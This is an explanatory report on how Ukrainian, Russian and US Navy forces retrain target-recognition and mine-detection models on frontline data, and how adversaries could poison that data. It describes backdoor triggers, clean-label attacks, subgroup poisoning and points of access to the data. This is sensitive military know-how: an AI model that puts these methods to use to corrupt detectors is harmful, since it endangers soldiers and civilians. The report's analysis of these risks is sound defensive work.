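# Rapid wartime retraining on frontline data and its exposure to data poisoning

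## How a detection model is retrained in wartime and how its data can be poisoned

Automatic target recognition is software that detects, classifies and tracks possible targets in sensor data such as drone video, thermal images or sound. Current versions use machine learning. Engineers train a model on labelled examples of tanks, trucks and guns, and the model then marks similar objects in new footage. War changes what those objects look like, so armed forces keep collecting examples and retraining the model, in some cases within days or weeks. The retraining cycle consists of the steps from collecting new data to releasing an updated model, and the time they take. Much of the new data comes from the front, where the enemy influences what cameras record. Data poisoning is the deliberate shaping of training data so that the model trained on it behaves wrongly.

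### One cycle, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a drone unit uses a vehicle detector that reliably marks a certain enemy armoured carrier. The enemy's crews then hang new netting over their carriers. The netting breaks up the outline and covers the wheels, and the detector starts to miss them. The pilots can still make out the carriers by eye, so they notice and report the misses, and a development team behind the front begins a retraining cycle.

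The team first collects footage from the unit's own drones, from neighbouring units and from clips on social media. Ukrainian companies draw on similar sources, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Most of the video shows empty fields, so the team has to select which frames to use. Say it keeps 2,000, of which 40 show a carrier under the new netting. It favours frames on which the old detector failed, because those add the most to the training. This is sensible, but it gives anyone who can produce footage the old detector handles badly a better than average chance of getting it into the training set.

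Next, a person labels the data by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming its type. Volunteers and private companies have shared this work with Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Netting hides the details that distinguish a carrier from a truck, so labellers give a few boxes the wrong name and miss a few carriers.

The team can either fine-tune the existing detector or train a new one. Fine-tuning trains the existing detector further on the new frames, which needs little data and little computing. Training afresh discards that detector and uses everything in the training window, the span of past data used to train the current model. In practice the two overlap, since a team that starts over usually fine-tunes a general-purpose vision model instead of building one from nothing. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch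 research organisation TNO fine-tuned such a model on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 types of military vehicle. In a set that small, a single image is about 4 percent of the training data for its type.

The team then tests the new detector on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian ministry maintains a separate test set in which a given tank also appears in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. The hypothetical team has only 40 frames of the new netting, so each frame it holds back for testing leaves one fewer for training.

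If the scores are good enough, the team releases the model and units load it onto their drones. New footage comes back within days, some of it recorded only because the new model flagged something. Meanwhile, the enemy notices that drones are hitting netted carriers again and tries something else.

### Why a model that never changes also fails

If the team never retrained the model, it could keep the enemy out of its training data, but the model would become less accurate because of drift, which is change in the real world after the training data was collected. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this problem distribution shift, in which the data after deployment follow a different distribution from the training data and the model's performance degrades.

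Stein and colleagues measured how much netting alone can reduce a detector's accuracy. Their detector, fine-tuned on uncovered vehicles, scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncovered vehicles and 60.4 on vehicles under netting. The score reflects both how well the detector places the box and whether it names the vehicle type correctly. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle stayed plainly visible, so netting mainly reduced the detector's ability to tell one type from another. Seen from a drone's height, a netted carrier might blend into the background completely, which the experiment does not measure.

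*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) reports a similar drop in performance on sound recordings from the Ukrainian front. It tested a model from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that uses microphones to detect drones. The model detected 94 percent of the clips containing a small drone in winter recordings, but only 60 percent in spring recordings from new places. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed drones and false alarms, fell from 96 to 69. The spring recordings came entirely from combat zones and the winter recordings only partly, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the season.

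An enemy can also cause drift on purpose. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from RNL, a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas, describes Russian military trucks painted in zebra stripes to defeat machine vision. Todd Humphreys of RNL says such trucks are "unlikely to appear in training data".

Edited photographs can partly replace frontline footage. Stein and colleagues had an image-editing model add netting to their old photographs, and the detector's score on real netting rose from 60.4 to 74.8 with no real camouflaged vehicles in its training set. The method did worse with multispectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the editing model could not reproduce from a text description. In that case the detector's average score fell slightly, and it recovered only after the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 image pairs made from real photographs.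 A team most needs pictures from the front when a covering is really new.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning how retraining can expose civilian systems to poisoning. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack.

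### Poisoning, evasion and honest error

The netting by itself is evasion, because it causes a finished model to make errors in use without affecting its training. Once drones have filmed the netted carriers and labellers have marked them correctly, that footage makes the next detector better. Poisoning begins when somebody shapes the data to influence the next model. The enemy might, for instance, want the next detector to associate the netting with harmless trucks.

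Honest labelling errors can have the same effect as deliberate poisoning. A tired volunteer who labels a netted carrier as a truck produces the same training example as a saboteur who does it on purpose. Careful labellers can make mistakes too. Vilhurin and colleagues put all small drones into one class because people often cannot tell the types apart by ear. Honest mistakes tend to scatter, but netting that confuses one labeller will probably confuse the next in the same way, so a cluster of identical mistakes is only weak evidence of sabotage.

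Joint guidance from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and other US and allied agencies lists the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Separating them makes sense because they call for different remedies, but in the example all three can occur in the same 40 frames.

### What a poisoner may want

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, sorts poisoning by its aim, much as NIST does. The crudest aim is to make the detector less accurate overall, for example by scattering wrong labels across the whole batch. According to NIST, ordinary performance measures usually reveal such an attack, and simple label-flipping may require changing a large share of the data. The invented team would see the bad score and hold the release, but it would lose a retraining cycle, and the netted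 carriers would stay hidden for longer.

A subtler attacker wants the detector to make one chosen mistake, such as ignoring carriers under the new netting, and to work normally otherwise. The poison rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, can understate this threat. Suppose the attacker controls 20 of the 2,000 new frames. The poison rate is 1 percent if the team fine-tunes on the new batch alone, and about 0.02 percent if it trains afresh on the batch and 100,000 older frames. But if all 20 frames show netted carriers and make up half of the batch's examples of them, the attacker controls half of the examples of netted carriers either way, because the older archive contains none. NIST describes such attacks on a subgroup of the data, and they need fewer poisoned examples when the subgroup is small, as it is for something that has only just appeared at the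 front.

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present in the input. If the pattern is a yellow disc on the carrier's roof, for example, the new detector might find the carrier under its netting but report nothing when the disc is there. The model still passes its tests because the team's test set contains no yellow discs. Hershkovitz notes more generally that a well-designed attack leaves accuracy on clean data high, and that the model can receive full certification with the fault still inside. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore argues for measuring attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the pattern that produce the attacker's result, alongside accuracy on clean tests. Researchers who planted the pattern can measure this easily, but a defender would first have to know what the pattern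 is.

Fine-tuning the old model may preserve a backdoor from an earlier poisoned batch. NIST mentions backdoors designed to survive later fine-tuning of a model's last layers on clean data. Training afresh from a general-purpose model removes the backdoor only if that model is clean and the poisoned frames have dropped out of the training data.

An attacker can pursue any of these aims with two kinds of poisoned example. In wrong-label poisoning, the label doesn't match the picture, such as a netted carrier labelled "truck". A checker who opens the frame has a fair chance of catching it. Clean-label poisoning uses examples whose labels look correct to a human checker, so checking labels does not help. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels in a correctly labelled picture of a truck to make the model more likely to confuse trucks with netted carriers. NIST considers clean-label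 attacks more realistic because the attacker needs no control over labelling, but adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, cites a clean-label attack that succeeded at very small poison rates, so they do not always need more.

### Where an adversary can reach the data

An enemy whose only access is the ground in front of the drone can control the scene through paint, netting, printed patterns, where vehicles stand and when they move. It cannot directly change the labels, edit the recorded pixels or choose the frames. It can still cause false labels with a staged scene or a decoy, for example when a labeller mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data at the time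 of use. An enemy at the front has an advantage over a hacker here, because a crew that painted a disc on its vehicle's roof when the training footage was recorded can paint it there again when the retrained model is in use.

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), another TNO study, considers roughly this kind of adversary, who fixes patches to vehicles or buildings that the defender is likely to film. In the attack tested, however, the adversary also changed the labels of the patched images, which someone who only places patches cannot do. Even then, the attack needed a large share of the training set, so the study is weak evidence that patches alone would work.

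Other adversaries supply files or labels. One may post doctored video where the team will find it, upload through a partner unit whose material nobody questions, or work for a labelling contractor. Someone who supplies files can edit pixels, add a pattern digitally and falsify the time and place of recording, but the team usually does the labelling. A labeller can misname or skip vehicles but cannot change the images. Neither can alter other people's contributions or be sure that a given frame will be selected. Liezenga and colleagues think it unrealistic that an attacker could add invisible noise to military imagery, because strict security protects the data and the cameras. That seems fair for footage straight from a unit's own drones, but this protection does not extend to clips from the internet. The same researchers warn that military developers increasingly rely on open datasets and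 ready-made models.

An adversary with access to the data store, whether an insider or an intruder, can do the most damage. They can rewrite images and labels that others supplied honestly, or delete the correctly labelled netted carriers so that only the false ones remain. If the same store holds the provenance records, which show where data came from and who handled it, and the held-out test set, the adversary can alter those too, and with them the score that decides whether the model is released. But access to the store doesn't let them change the scene in front of a drone next month. A backdoor would therefore need either an accomplice at the front or a pattern that will appear anyway, such as the new netting.

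NIST cautions that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. This caution applies most to attacks on the data store and least to a crew that parks its vehicle where a drone will film it. There is clear interest in trying such attacks. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, argues for using poisoning against the military AI of China and Russia.

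Suppose the invented team cuts its retraining cycle from six weeks to six days. This could raise or lower its exposure to poisoning. The adversary gets more chances to insert poisoned data, and the new batches are small enough for a few frames to matter. But a poisoned model may stay in service for less time, and the adversary has less time to study each model before the next replaces it. The team also has to work out what it can check in its frames and in the finished model within six days.

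## What is documented about retraining in Ukraine, Russia and the US Navy

Armed forces rarely publish how long they take to retrain a model. The US Navy reports that it has cut the time it takes to update its mine-detection models from six months to less than a week. Zvook, the Ukrainian acoustic network, needs about a week to gather recordings of a new type of drone. No comparable figure is public for Avengers, Ukraine's main system for finding Russian vehicles in drone video, or for any Russian system.

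Public accounts contain more detail about where the training data comes from. Readers can use them to judge, for each system, what an enemy could influence by altering the scene in front of the camera, supplying files or labels, or tampering with the data store from inside.

### Avengers, from roadside cameras to five million frames

CSIS's interview study of March 2025 traces the history of Avengers, which began in 2022 as a volunteer project and later joined Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. At the start of the full-scale invasion, Russian columns were moving along Ukraine's roads, so the volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras beside major roads. They labelled it and trained models that recognised vehicles and read their location from the metadata.

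After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely in most areas, and the roadside footage and the models trained on it lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which was harder to work with because the viewing angle, resolution and apparent size of objects all varied. There was also far more of it. This drift was larger than that caused by new netting on a carrier, because the cameras had changed as well as the scene.

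In 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. The Avengers team wanted models that would help analysts with labelling, but it needed labelled data to train them, so people had to do the first round by hand. The ministry was short of staff for this, so volunteers and companies helped. The team wrote standards covering resolution, season, metadata and other factors to keep the labels consistent. It called the result a "universal military data set", from which it can filter smaller sets for particular uses.

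Shared standards reduce honest disagreement between labellers, which should make a saboteur's labels easier to spot if someone compares different people's labels for the same frames. No public account describes such a comparison. Using models to help with labelling can also introduce errors without an attacker. If the current model misses netted carriers and a tired labeller accepts its suggestions, the error enters the next training set as a correct-looking label. Labelling may have become more centralised since the early period. Deputy Minister Yurii Myronenko said in 2025 that a dedicated team of specialists was continuously labelling new videos, according to *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

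Avengers and outside developers train many small models instead of a single large one. Each handles one kind of data, such as footage from a particular drone or from satellites. CSIS reports that these models were much more accurate than one comprehensive model, and small models also run on the cheap chips that drones carry. The team also uses the separate test set described earlier, which it calls its validation set, to measure the models' false alarms.

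Training small models on subsets of the data can increase the share of poisoned frames, but it limits the damage to the drones that use the affected model. Suppose an attacker gets 20 frames into a dataset of 5 million, a poison rate of 0.0004 percent. If a developer then selects 5,000 frames from one type of drone to train a small model, and all 20 poisoned frames are among them, the rate rises a thousandfold to 0.4 percent.

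Most of the data now comes from DELTA, the military's battlefield management system, which combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports on a shared digital map. According to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a 2026 announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the Avengers dataset holds 5 million labelled frames and grows continuously. The detection system trained on it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Myronenko's 2025 figure was over 50,000, for fixed-wing drones along the front.

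Only a small part of this video can end up in the training set. Myronenko said that thousands of videos arrived every day, which would add up to tens of thousands within weeks. The ministry's March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes frames from tens of thousands of combat flights in total. A person or program therefore chooses which footage to label. The ministry has not published how this footage is chosen, although the choice determines whether an attacker's footage gets in.

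The way operators watch live video may influence which footage is used for retraining. Vezha, DELTA's streaming module, uses AI to rank streams by how much is happening in them, with combat and large movements at the top and mostly empty fields at the bottom. Human operators still do most of the classifying and logging. If the events they log later become training examples, which is plausible but unconfirmed, the current model's ranking would partly determine what people label for the next one. A carrier that the model misses in a quiet field would be less likely to reach a labeller. A blind spot created by poisoning could then last through several retraining cycles, because operators would rarely notice the footage needed to correct it.

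It is hard to tell from the published detection figures whether retraining keeps up with drift. The ministry's announcement says the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. *Smart weapons*, another page from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, makes the narrower claim that Vezha detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams, at 2.2 seconds per item. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, traces the same two numbers to a ministry report from 2025. Either the detection rate has not changed as the dataset grew, or the ministry is repeating an old measurement. The denominator is also unclear, because someone has to count the vehicles the software missed, and a vehicle hidden from both the software and the analysts is left out. The ministry gives no false alarm rate with the 70 percent figure.

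An older figure, which the ministry reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, is no easier to compare because it is a raw count from drones and fixed cameras. The count depends as much on how many vehicles Russia sent forward in a given week as on the quality of the model.

No published source gives the length of the retraining cycle. Myronenko said that the dataset is "updated daily", and CSIS writes that Ukrainian engineers "frequently retrain" their recognition models on new operational data. Neither statement gives the age of the model now in service, which could be months old even if the dataset grows every day.

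Russian crews can influence Avengers data by choosing what they leave in view of the drones. Supplying files directly is harder but conceivable, since Myronenko described the videos as coming from "diverse sources", which could include a partner unit or a compromised account. Labelling was easier to infiltrate when volunteers did much of it. An intruder who altered the central dataset could affect many models at once, including those that outside companies train on the ministry's platform.

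### Strike videos submitted for points

Ukrainian drone units have a strong reason to record their strikes. A government scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, also known as e-points, gives them points for each Russian soldier or vehicle they hit, and they exchange the points for drones and other equipment. If the recordings are also used to train detectors, the scheme's rules affect what the detectors learn.

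According to Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, a unit needs video from the attacking drone as it approaches the target and footage from a second drone that shows the result. The unit uploads both videos to DELTA, where teams from the digital ministry and the state communications service verify them. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) confirms that each claim still needs at least two supporting videos. For *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, BBC reporters met some of the analysts in Kyiv, who go through thousands of hits a day and classify each target as hit or destroyed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) reports 820,000 targets hit in a year, or about 2,200 a day, which is consistent with the BBC's account.

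Some of this footage probably reaches the training set, but no official statement confirms it. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, published on a government site, says that strikes are confirmed by video inside DELTA, and the Ministry of Defence names DELTA as the main source of Avengers data. UNITED24 Media's account of how Ukraine's war data trains AI also mentions real footage of drones targeting individuals. However, DELTA holds much besides strike claims, so the shared system shows only that the footage could be used for training. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme, praised it to the BBC for "quality data", but he was talking about statistics that guide military decisions. Developers would have good reason to want the clips, because each comes with an analyst's judgement about what the drone hit.

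The most prominent allegation that Ukrainian units submitted false clips turned out to be a Russian fabrication. A video on Russian Telegram channels claimed that soldiers were uploading fake, outdated or AI-generated strikes to DELTA, using material bought on a site called StrikeVidMarket. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found no working site of that name. The first reports had appeared on a channel that impersonated a Ukrainian brigade, and an analysis tool gave a 99.3 percent probability that the narrator's voice was AI-generated. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has an interest in the outcome, but its evidence against this video is good. It also says that DELTA has ways to verify uploads, but doesn't describe them.

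One soldier described a different kind of abuse to the BBC, saying that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. This is a single account and does not describe fabricated video, but it would still matter for training. If two units submit the same strike from different angles, one vehicle is counted twice in the dataset. If a crew films another attack on a wreck, the wreck may be labelled as a working vehicle. A detector trained on many mislabelled wrecks could direct drones at vehicles that are already destroyed.

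The points also influence which targets crews look for. Shevko reports that when strikes on infantry earned few points, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles while soldiers on foot came dangerously close. The government raised the points for infantry several times. Strikes deep behind Russian lines often earn nothing, because no second drone is there to film them. A training set drawn from rewarded strikes would therefore have many examples of high-scoring targets near the front and few of targets that crews cannot prove they hit.

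The two-video rule makes it harder to invent a strike, since the recordings have to match. It offers less protection against decoys. A drone can film a real explosion on an inflatable tank from two angles, and the target will be recorded as a tank unless an analyst recognises the decoy. A Russian crew can build a decoy without access to DELTA, whereas a dishonest submission requires someone inside a Ukrainian unit and must also get past the analysts.

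### Zvook, where one remote update reaches every sensor

Zvook listens for drones and missiles that fly too low for radar to detect well. CSIS describes a network covering about 20,000 square kilometres, with stations that cost around $500 each. At each station, a curved mirror concentrates sound onto a microphone, and a small computer separates possible threats from birds, cars and voices. A model then classifies the type of threat, such as a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone with a petrol engine. A detection usually appears in DELTA within 12 seconds. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent.

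When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it. It then remotely updates the software on all the stations so that they can recognise the sound. The week is one of the few published figures for how long any part of a wartime retraining cycle takes, and it covers only data collection. CSIS gives no figures for labelling, training, testing or the update itself, so the full cycle must be longer. Changes in season and location are also a reason to retrain. In the test on spring recordings described earlier, a Zvook model lost much of its accuracy when both changed.

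Russia flies every drone recorded in such a dataset, and it chooses the engine, the route and how often the drone flies during that first week. A week of recordings might come from only a handful of flights, and anything unusual about them would then strongly affect the model. Russia could poison the model by arranging the early flights to train it on a misleading sound. Nobody has reported such an attempt, and it would require Russia to give up some of the surprise of a new weapon.

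An attacker would need access to a station, or to the people who handle the files, to supply false recordings directly. The stations are cheap and scattered across a large area, so they are presumably hard to guard, but an intruder at one station would affect only the recordings from that station. Someone who altered the central collection could affect the entire network with the next update.

According to CSIS, Ukraine keeps many of its radars switched off by default to hide them from Russian attack, and turns them on mainly in response to acoustic alerts. If a poisoned or outdated acoustic model misses a drone, the radar that might have detected it could stay off.

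### ZIR and OCHI, which have data but no published cycle

ZIR is a targeting module about the size of a bar of soap, made by the Ukrainian company ZIR System. It combines a camera, a small computer and a pretrained model, and manufacturers can attach it to many kinds of strike drone. CSIS reports that the software locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away and can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, tanks and several other types. Fitting the kit to a new drone takes several weeks to a month, but that figure concerns hardware and does not show how often the company retrains the model.

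The company trained the model on open-source data, but CSIS does not list what that data included. An adversary could have supplied some of it by posting clips online. If a false example led the model to confuse minivans with military trucks, civilians would bear the consequences. A pilot cut off by jamming could not correct the mistake, because the module is built to keep flying towards its target.

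The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) documents Russian sources using AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim territory their forces have not taken. The institute, a Washington research organisation, sees this as largely a grassroots effort by military bloggers. The videos are meant to persuade people, and there is no evidence that any have entered a training set. But a developer who collects clips from Russian channels could include them by accident. Whether they would harm a detector depends on what the bloggers changed. A flag added to a real building might have no effect, while a fake vehicle would teach the model details that no real vehicle has.

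OCHI is a non-profit Ukrainian system that shows commanders the video of nearby drone crews side by side on one screen. Its team later realised that the video was valuable as a record of the war and began to store it. In the Reuters report *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, Hunder (2024) writes that OCHI has collected 2 million hours of video since 2022 from more than 15,000 crews, and that five or six terabytes of new data are added each day.

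OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Hunder that the footage could train models to spot targets and assess weapons, but no public account describes a fielded model trained on OCHI's archive. Selecting and labelling frames from so much video would take an enormous amount of work. Anyone who does it will find Russian positions and decoys throughout the archive, as in any frontline video. So many crews contribute that one dishonest crew could supply only a tiny share of the total, though it might supply most of the footage of its own sector. An intruder could in principle alter several years of the archive's footage, and a developer who relied on the archive for older examples would have few other records to compare it with.

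### Project AMMO and the US Navy's mine detectors

The US Navy's Project AMMO has the fullest public record of any of these programmes. It concerns underwater drones that scan the seabed for mines with sonar. Onboard models mark suspicious objects, and sailors review the images to separate explosives from harmless objects like fish traps. In 2022 the Navy began working with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. According to Verdict (2024), the problem was that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments.

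DIU hired Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases to build tools that track the models, modify them and send them back to the drones. Other organisations, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, develop the recognition models, according to ExecutiveBiz's report on DIU's June 2024 announcement.

The Navy tried the complete cycle in an exercise in the fall of 2023. Commander Eli Ford said participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. The tools cut the time needed to update the underwater drones' models by 97 percent.

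Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the time needed to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week, according to Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU. Part of the gain came from sending new models to the drones remotely when they surface, instead of taking the drones out of the water to load each model. DIU officials also said that the AI had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines.

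The numbers are consistent. If the old update took about 180 days, a 97 percent cut leaves between five and six days. But the numbers probably come from the same trial, so their agreement adds little independent support.

In late April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, Stone's Reuters report of May 1, connects the award to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Updating the models to recognise unfamiliar mines could previously take up to six months, and Domino says it has cut this to days. The five companies' earlier contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the scope was already expanding beyond mines.

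Domino Data Lab gives conflicting figures for retraining and deployment times. It describes a cut from 12 months to 6 days for retraining and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment, but its case study *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives two weeks for both.

| Source | What the figure covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, reported by ExecutiveBiz | Updating models on underwater drones | No figure | 97 percent less time |
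| DIU, reported by Verdict | Updating models | 6 months | A few days |
| DIU official, quoted by Bloomberg | Deploying models | 6 months | Less than a week |
| Stone | Updating models for new mines | Up to 6 months | Days, according to Domino |
| Domino Data Lab, company page | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, company page | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, case study | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
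| Domino Data Lab, case study | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks |

The figures may differ partly because the sources measure from different starting points. Measuring from the drone's first image gives a longer cycle than measuring from when labelled data is ready, and none of these sources defines its starting point. The DIU figures deserve more weight because they come from the customer's side and refer to a particular exercise. They support an update time of several days under trial conditions.

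These sources do not establish that the Navy has retrained a model on Iranian mines within days. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". This is a seller's estimate for a hypothetical case. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment. An exercise is also easier than a war, because organisers normally know which objects they put on the seabed.

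In a real minefield, the enemy makes and places every mine the Navy could use as a training example. It chooses the mine's shape and coating and the seabed it lies on, and it can scatter harmless objects nearby that look similar on sonar. Much of this is also true of a vehicle covered in netting, but the Navy has fewer ways to compensate, because a mine stays where it was laid while a tank drives past many cameras in many settings. The Navy can reduce its dependence on the enemy's examples by adding captured mines, replicas or simulated sonar images, but it first needs to know what the new mine looks like.

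Objects are also harder to label correctly under water. An analyst can often recognise a vehicle in a clear drone image, but a sonar image may show only an echo and a shadow, so someone has to inspect the object more closely to be sure what it is. A team with several days to finish an update may have to label some objects before anyone has inspected them. An enemy that had planted convincing look-alikes would benefit from that haste, because sailors could mislabel them as mines.

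Ksiazek told Bloomberg that models need rapid retraining because a mine on sand looks different from one on rock or among debris. The Navy can record empty seabed in advance, without depending on an enemy's mines. Much of the adaptation to a new sea could therefore rely on data that is hard for an enemy to influence, with only the small set of data on real mines left exposed.

Sailors and contractors handle AMMO's data, which comes from the Navy's own drones, so outsiders have less access to its files and labels than to clips from social media. But the supply chain also includes several software companies and model developers. Joel Meyer, a Domino executive, called the company's platform "the glue" that spares users from working with separate tools and logins. The Navy can use this one platform to train models, monitor them in the field, identify failures and send out corrections, so an intruder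 with broad rights there could affect several steps at once.

### What is known about Russian retraining

Evidence on Russia comes mostly from Ukrainian and American analysts, and it covers weapons development far better than model retraining. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reports that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U, which selects its own targets, and that it continues to refine the drone's deployment despite civilian casualties. Russia could refine deployment without retraining the onboard model. Small Wars Journal (2026), in a notice of the same report, writes that Russia applies available AI tools, tests them in combat and then scales up what works. This process may or may not involve changing a model between tests.

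Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, a Ukrainian account from 2026, gives dates for Russia's AI weapons. In 2023 Russia began using machine vision to identify equipment in reconnaissance data, and the makers of the Lancet strike drone claimed to have added AI to it. In June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module. Later that year Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, and in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which also finds and strikes targets by itself. These dates show how quickly new weapons appear, but not how often engineers retrain the models inside them.

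Russia has also had more difficulty pooling its footage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that Russia still needed a shared cloud system to store frontline data and train models on it systematically, and that DELTA could give Ukraine an advantage. It added that the Kremlin was keeping volunteer groups, which had pioneered much of Russia's drone development, away from the front. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Russia no longer prioritizes building a single comprehensive automated command system. This makes a common training set on the scale of Avengers less likely, though separate programs can still exchange data.

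Separate collections would limit the spread of a poisoned example, since a Ukrainian decoy filmed for one manufacturer would not automatically reach the others. But each collection would be smaller, so every example would have more weight, and engineers would have less footage from elsewhere to compare with a suspicious clip. If a manufacturer also trained on civilian data, it would take in files from outside the military.

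The V2U's developers may get little feedback from its attacks. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted drones found none of the communication components an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS. A drone that cannot transmit and destroys itself on impact returns no video to show what it attacked or why. Its developers would depend on footage from other drones, test flights and whatever nearby observers could record, and they might learn of a systematic mistake only after many losses.

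The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Nothing in the footage points to poisoning, and a weak tracking program would be enough to explain the error. But Ukraine also uses decoys and camouflage, and Russian drones film them, so Ukrainian crews can influence Russian training data from the ground just as Russian crews can influence Ukraine's. Russia has not published how its labellers identify decoys or how long a corrected model takes to reach the front.

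## How Ukraine shares battlefield data with companies and allies

Ukraine has been pooling its training data and opening it to others, while Russia's appears to sit in separate collections. Since January 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has let companies, first Ukrainian and then foreign, train models on data the armed forces gathered. A false label in a shared dataset can affect many companies' products. But a shared dataset also draws on more sources, so each source has less influence and checkers have more data to compare it with.

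### The Brave1 Dataroom

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's programme for defence technology companies. In January 2026 it launched the Dataroom, a closed computing environment that runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, service members collected the data, which initially consisted of daylight and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Ukrainian companies that pass a security check use the data to train and test models for interceptor drones. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that the Dataroom was closed to foreign companies at first, mainly because the data was so sensitive.

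By June more than 100 companies had access to the Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The images came from different sensors and showed various kinds of aerial target in different weather and at different times of day.

The ministry has not said who labels these images. The companies train "their own" models and presumably keep them, though the ministry has published nothing on ownership. It also has not said whether Palantir's staff can access the data itself, which would make them another group of insiders. Russia needs no insider to influence the data, because it flies the Shaheds in the images and the drones that Zvook records.

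### The opening to allies in March 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which allows companies to train and test AI models with the defence ministry's software. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, a company sends a proposal, the ministry reviews it within 30 days, and the two sides sign an access agreement. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or a separate agreement. The resolution forbids any direct access that would let a user extract, copy or pass on the ministry's data.

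Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports the same limit. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described a platform for training models without giving away sensitive data. Elena Davlikanova writes in an article for CEPA, a policy research centre, that each company gets data tailored to its needs while the government keeps the full database. A company building a Shahed interceptor, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles but none of tanks or trenches. The ministry therefore supplies labelled frames, and the partner trains its own algorithm on them.

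In *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a video report for the German broadcaster DW, Ritters (2026) describes the March opening as "direct access" to more than 2 million hours of drone footage, with over five terabytes added every day. But the resolution rules out direct access. Both figures match those Reuters published in 2024 for OCHI's archive and probably come from its reporting, so the total is likely out of date.

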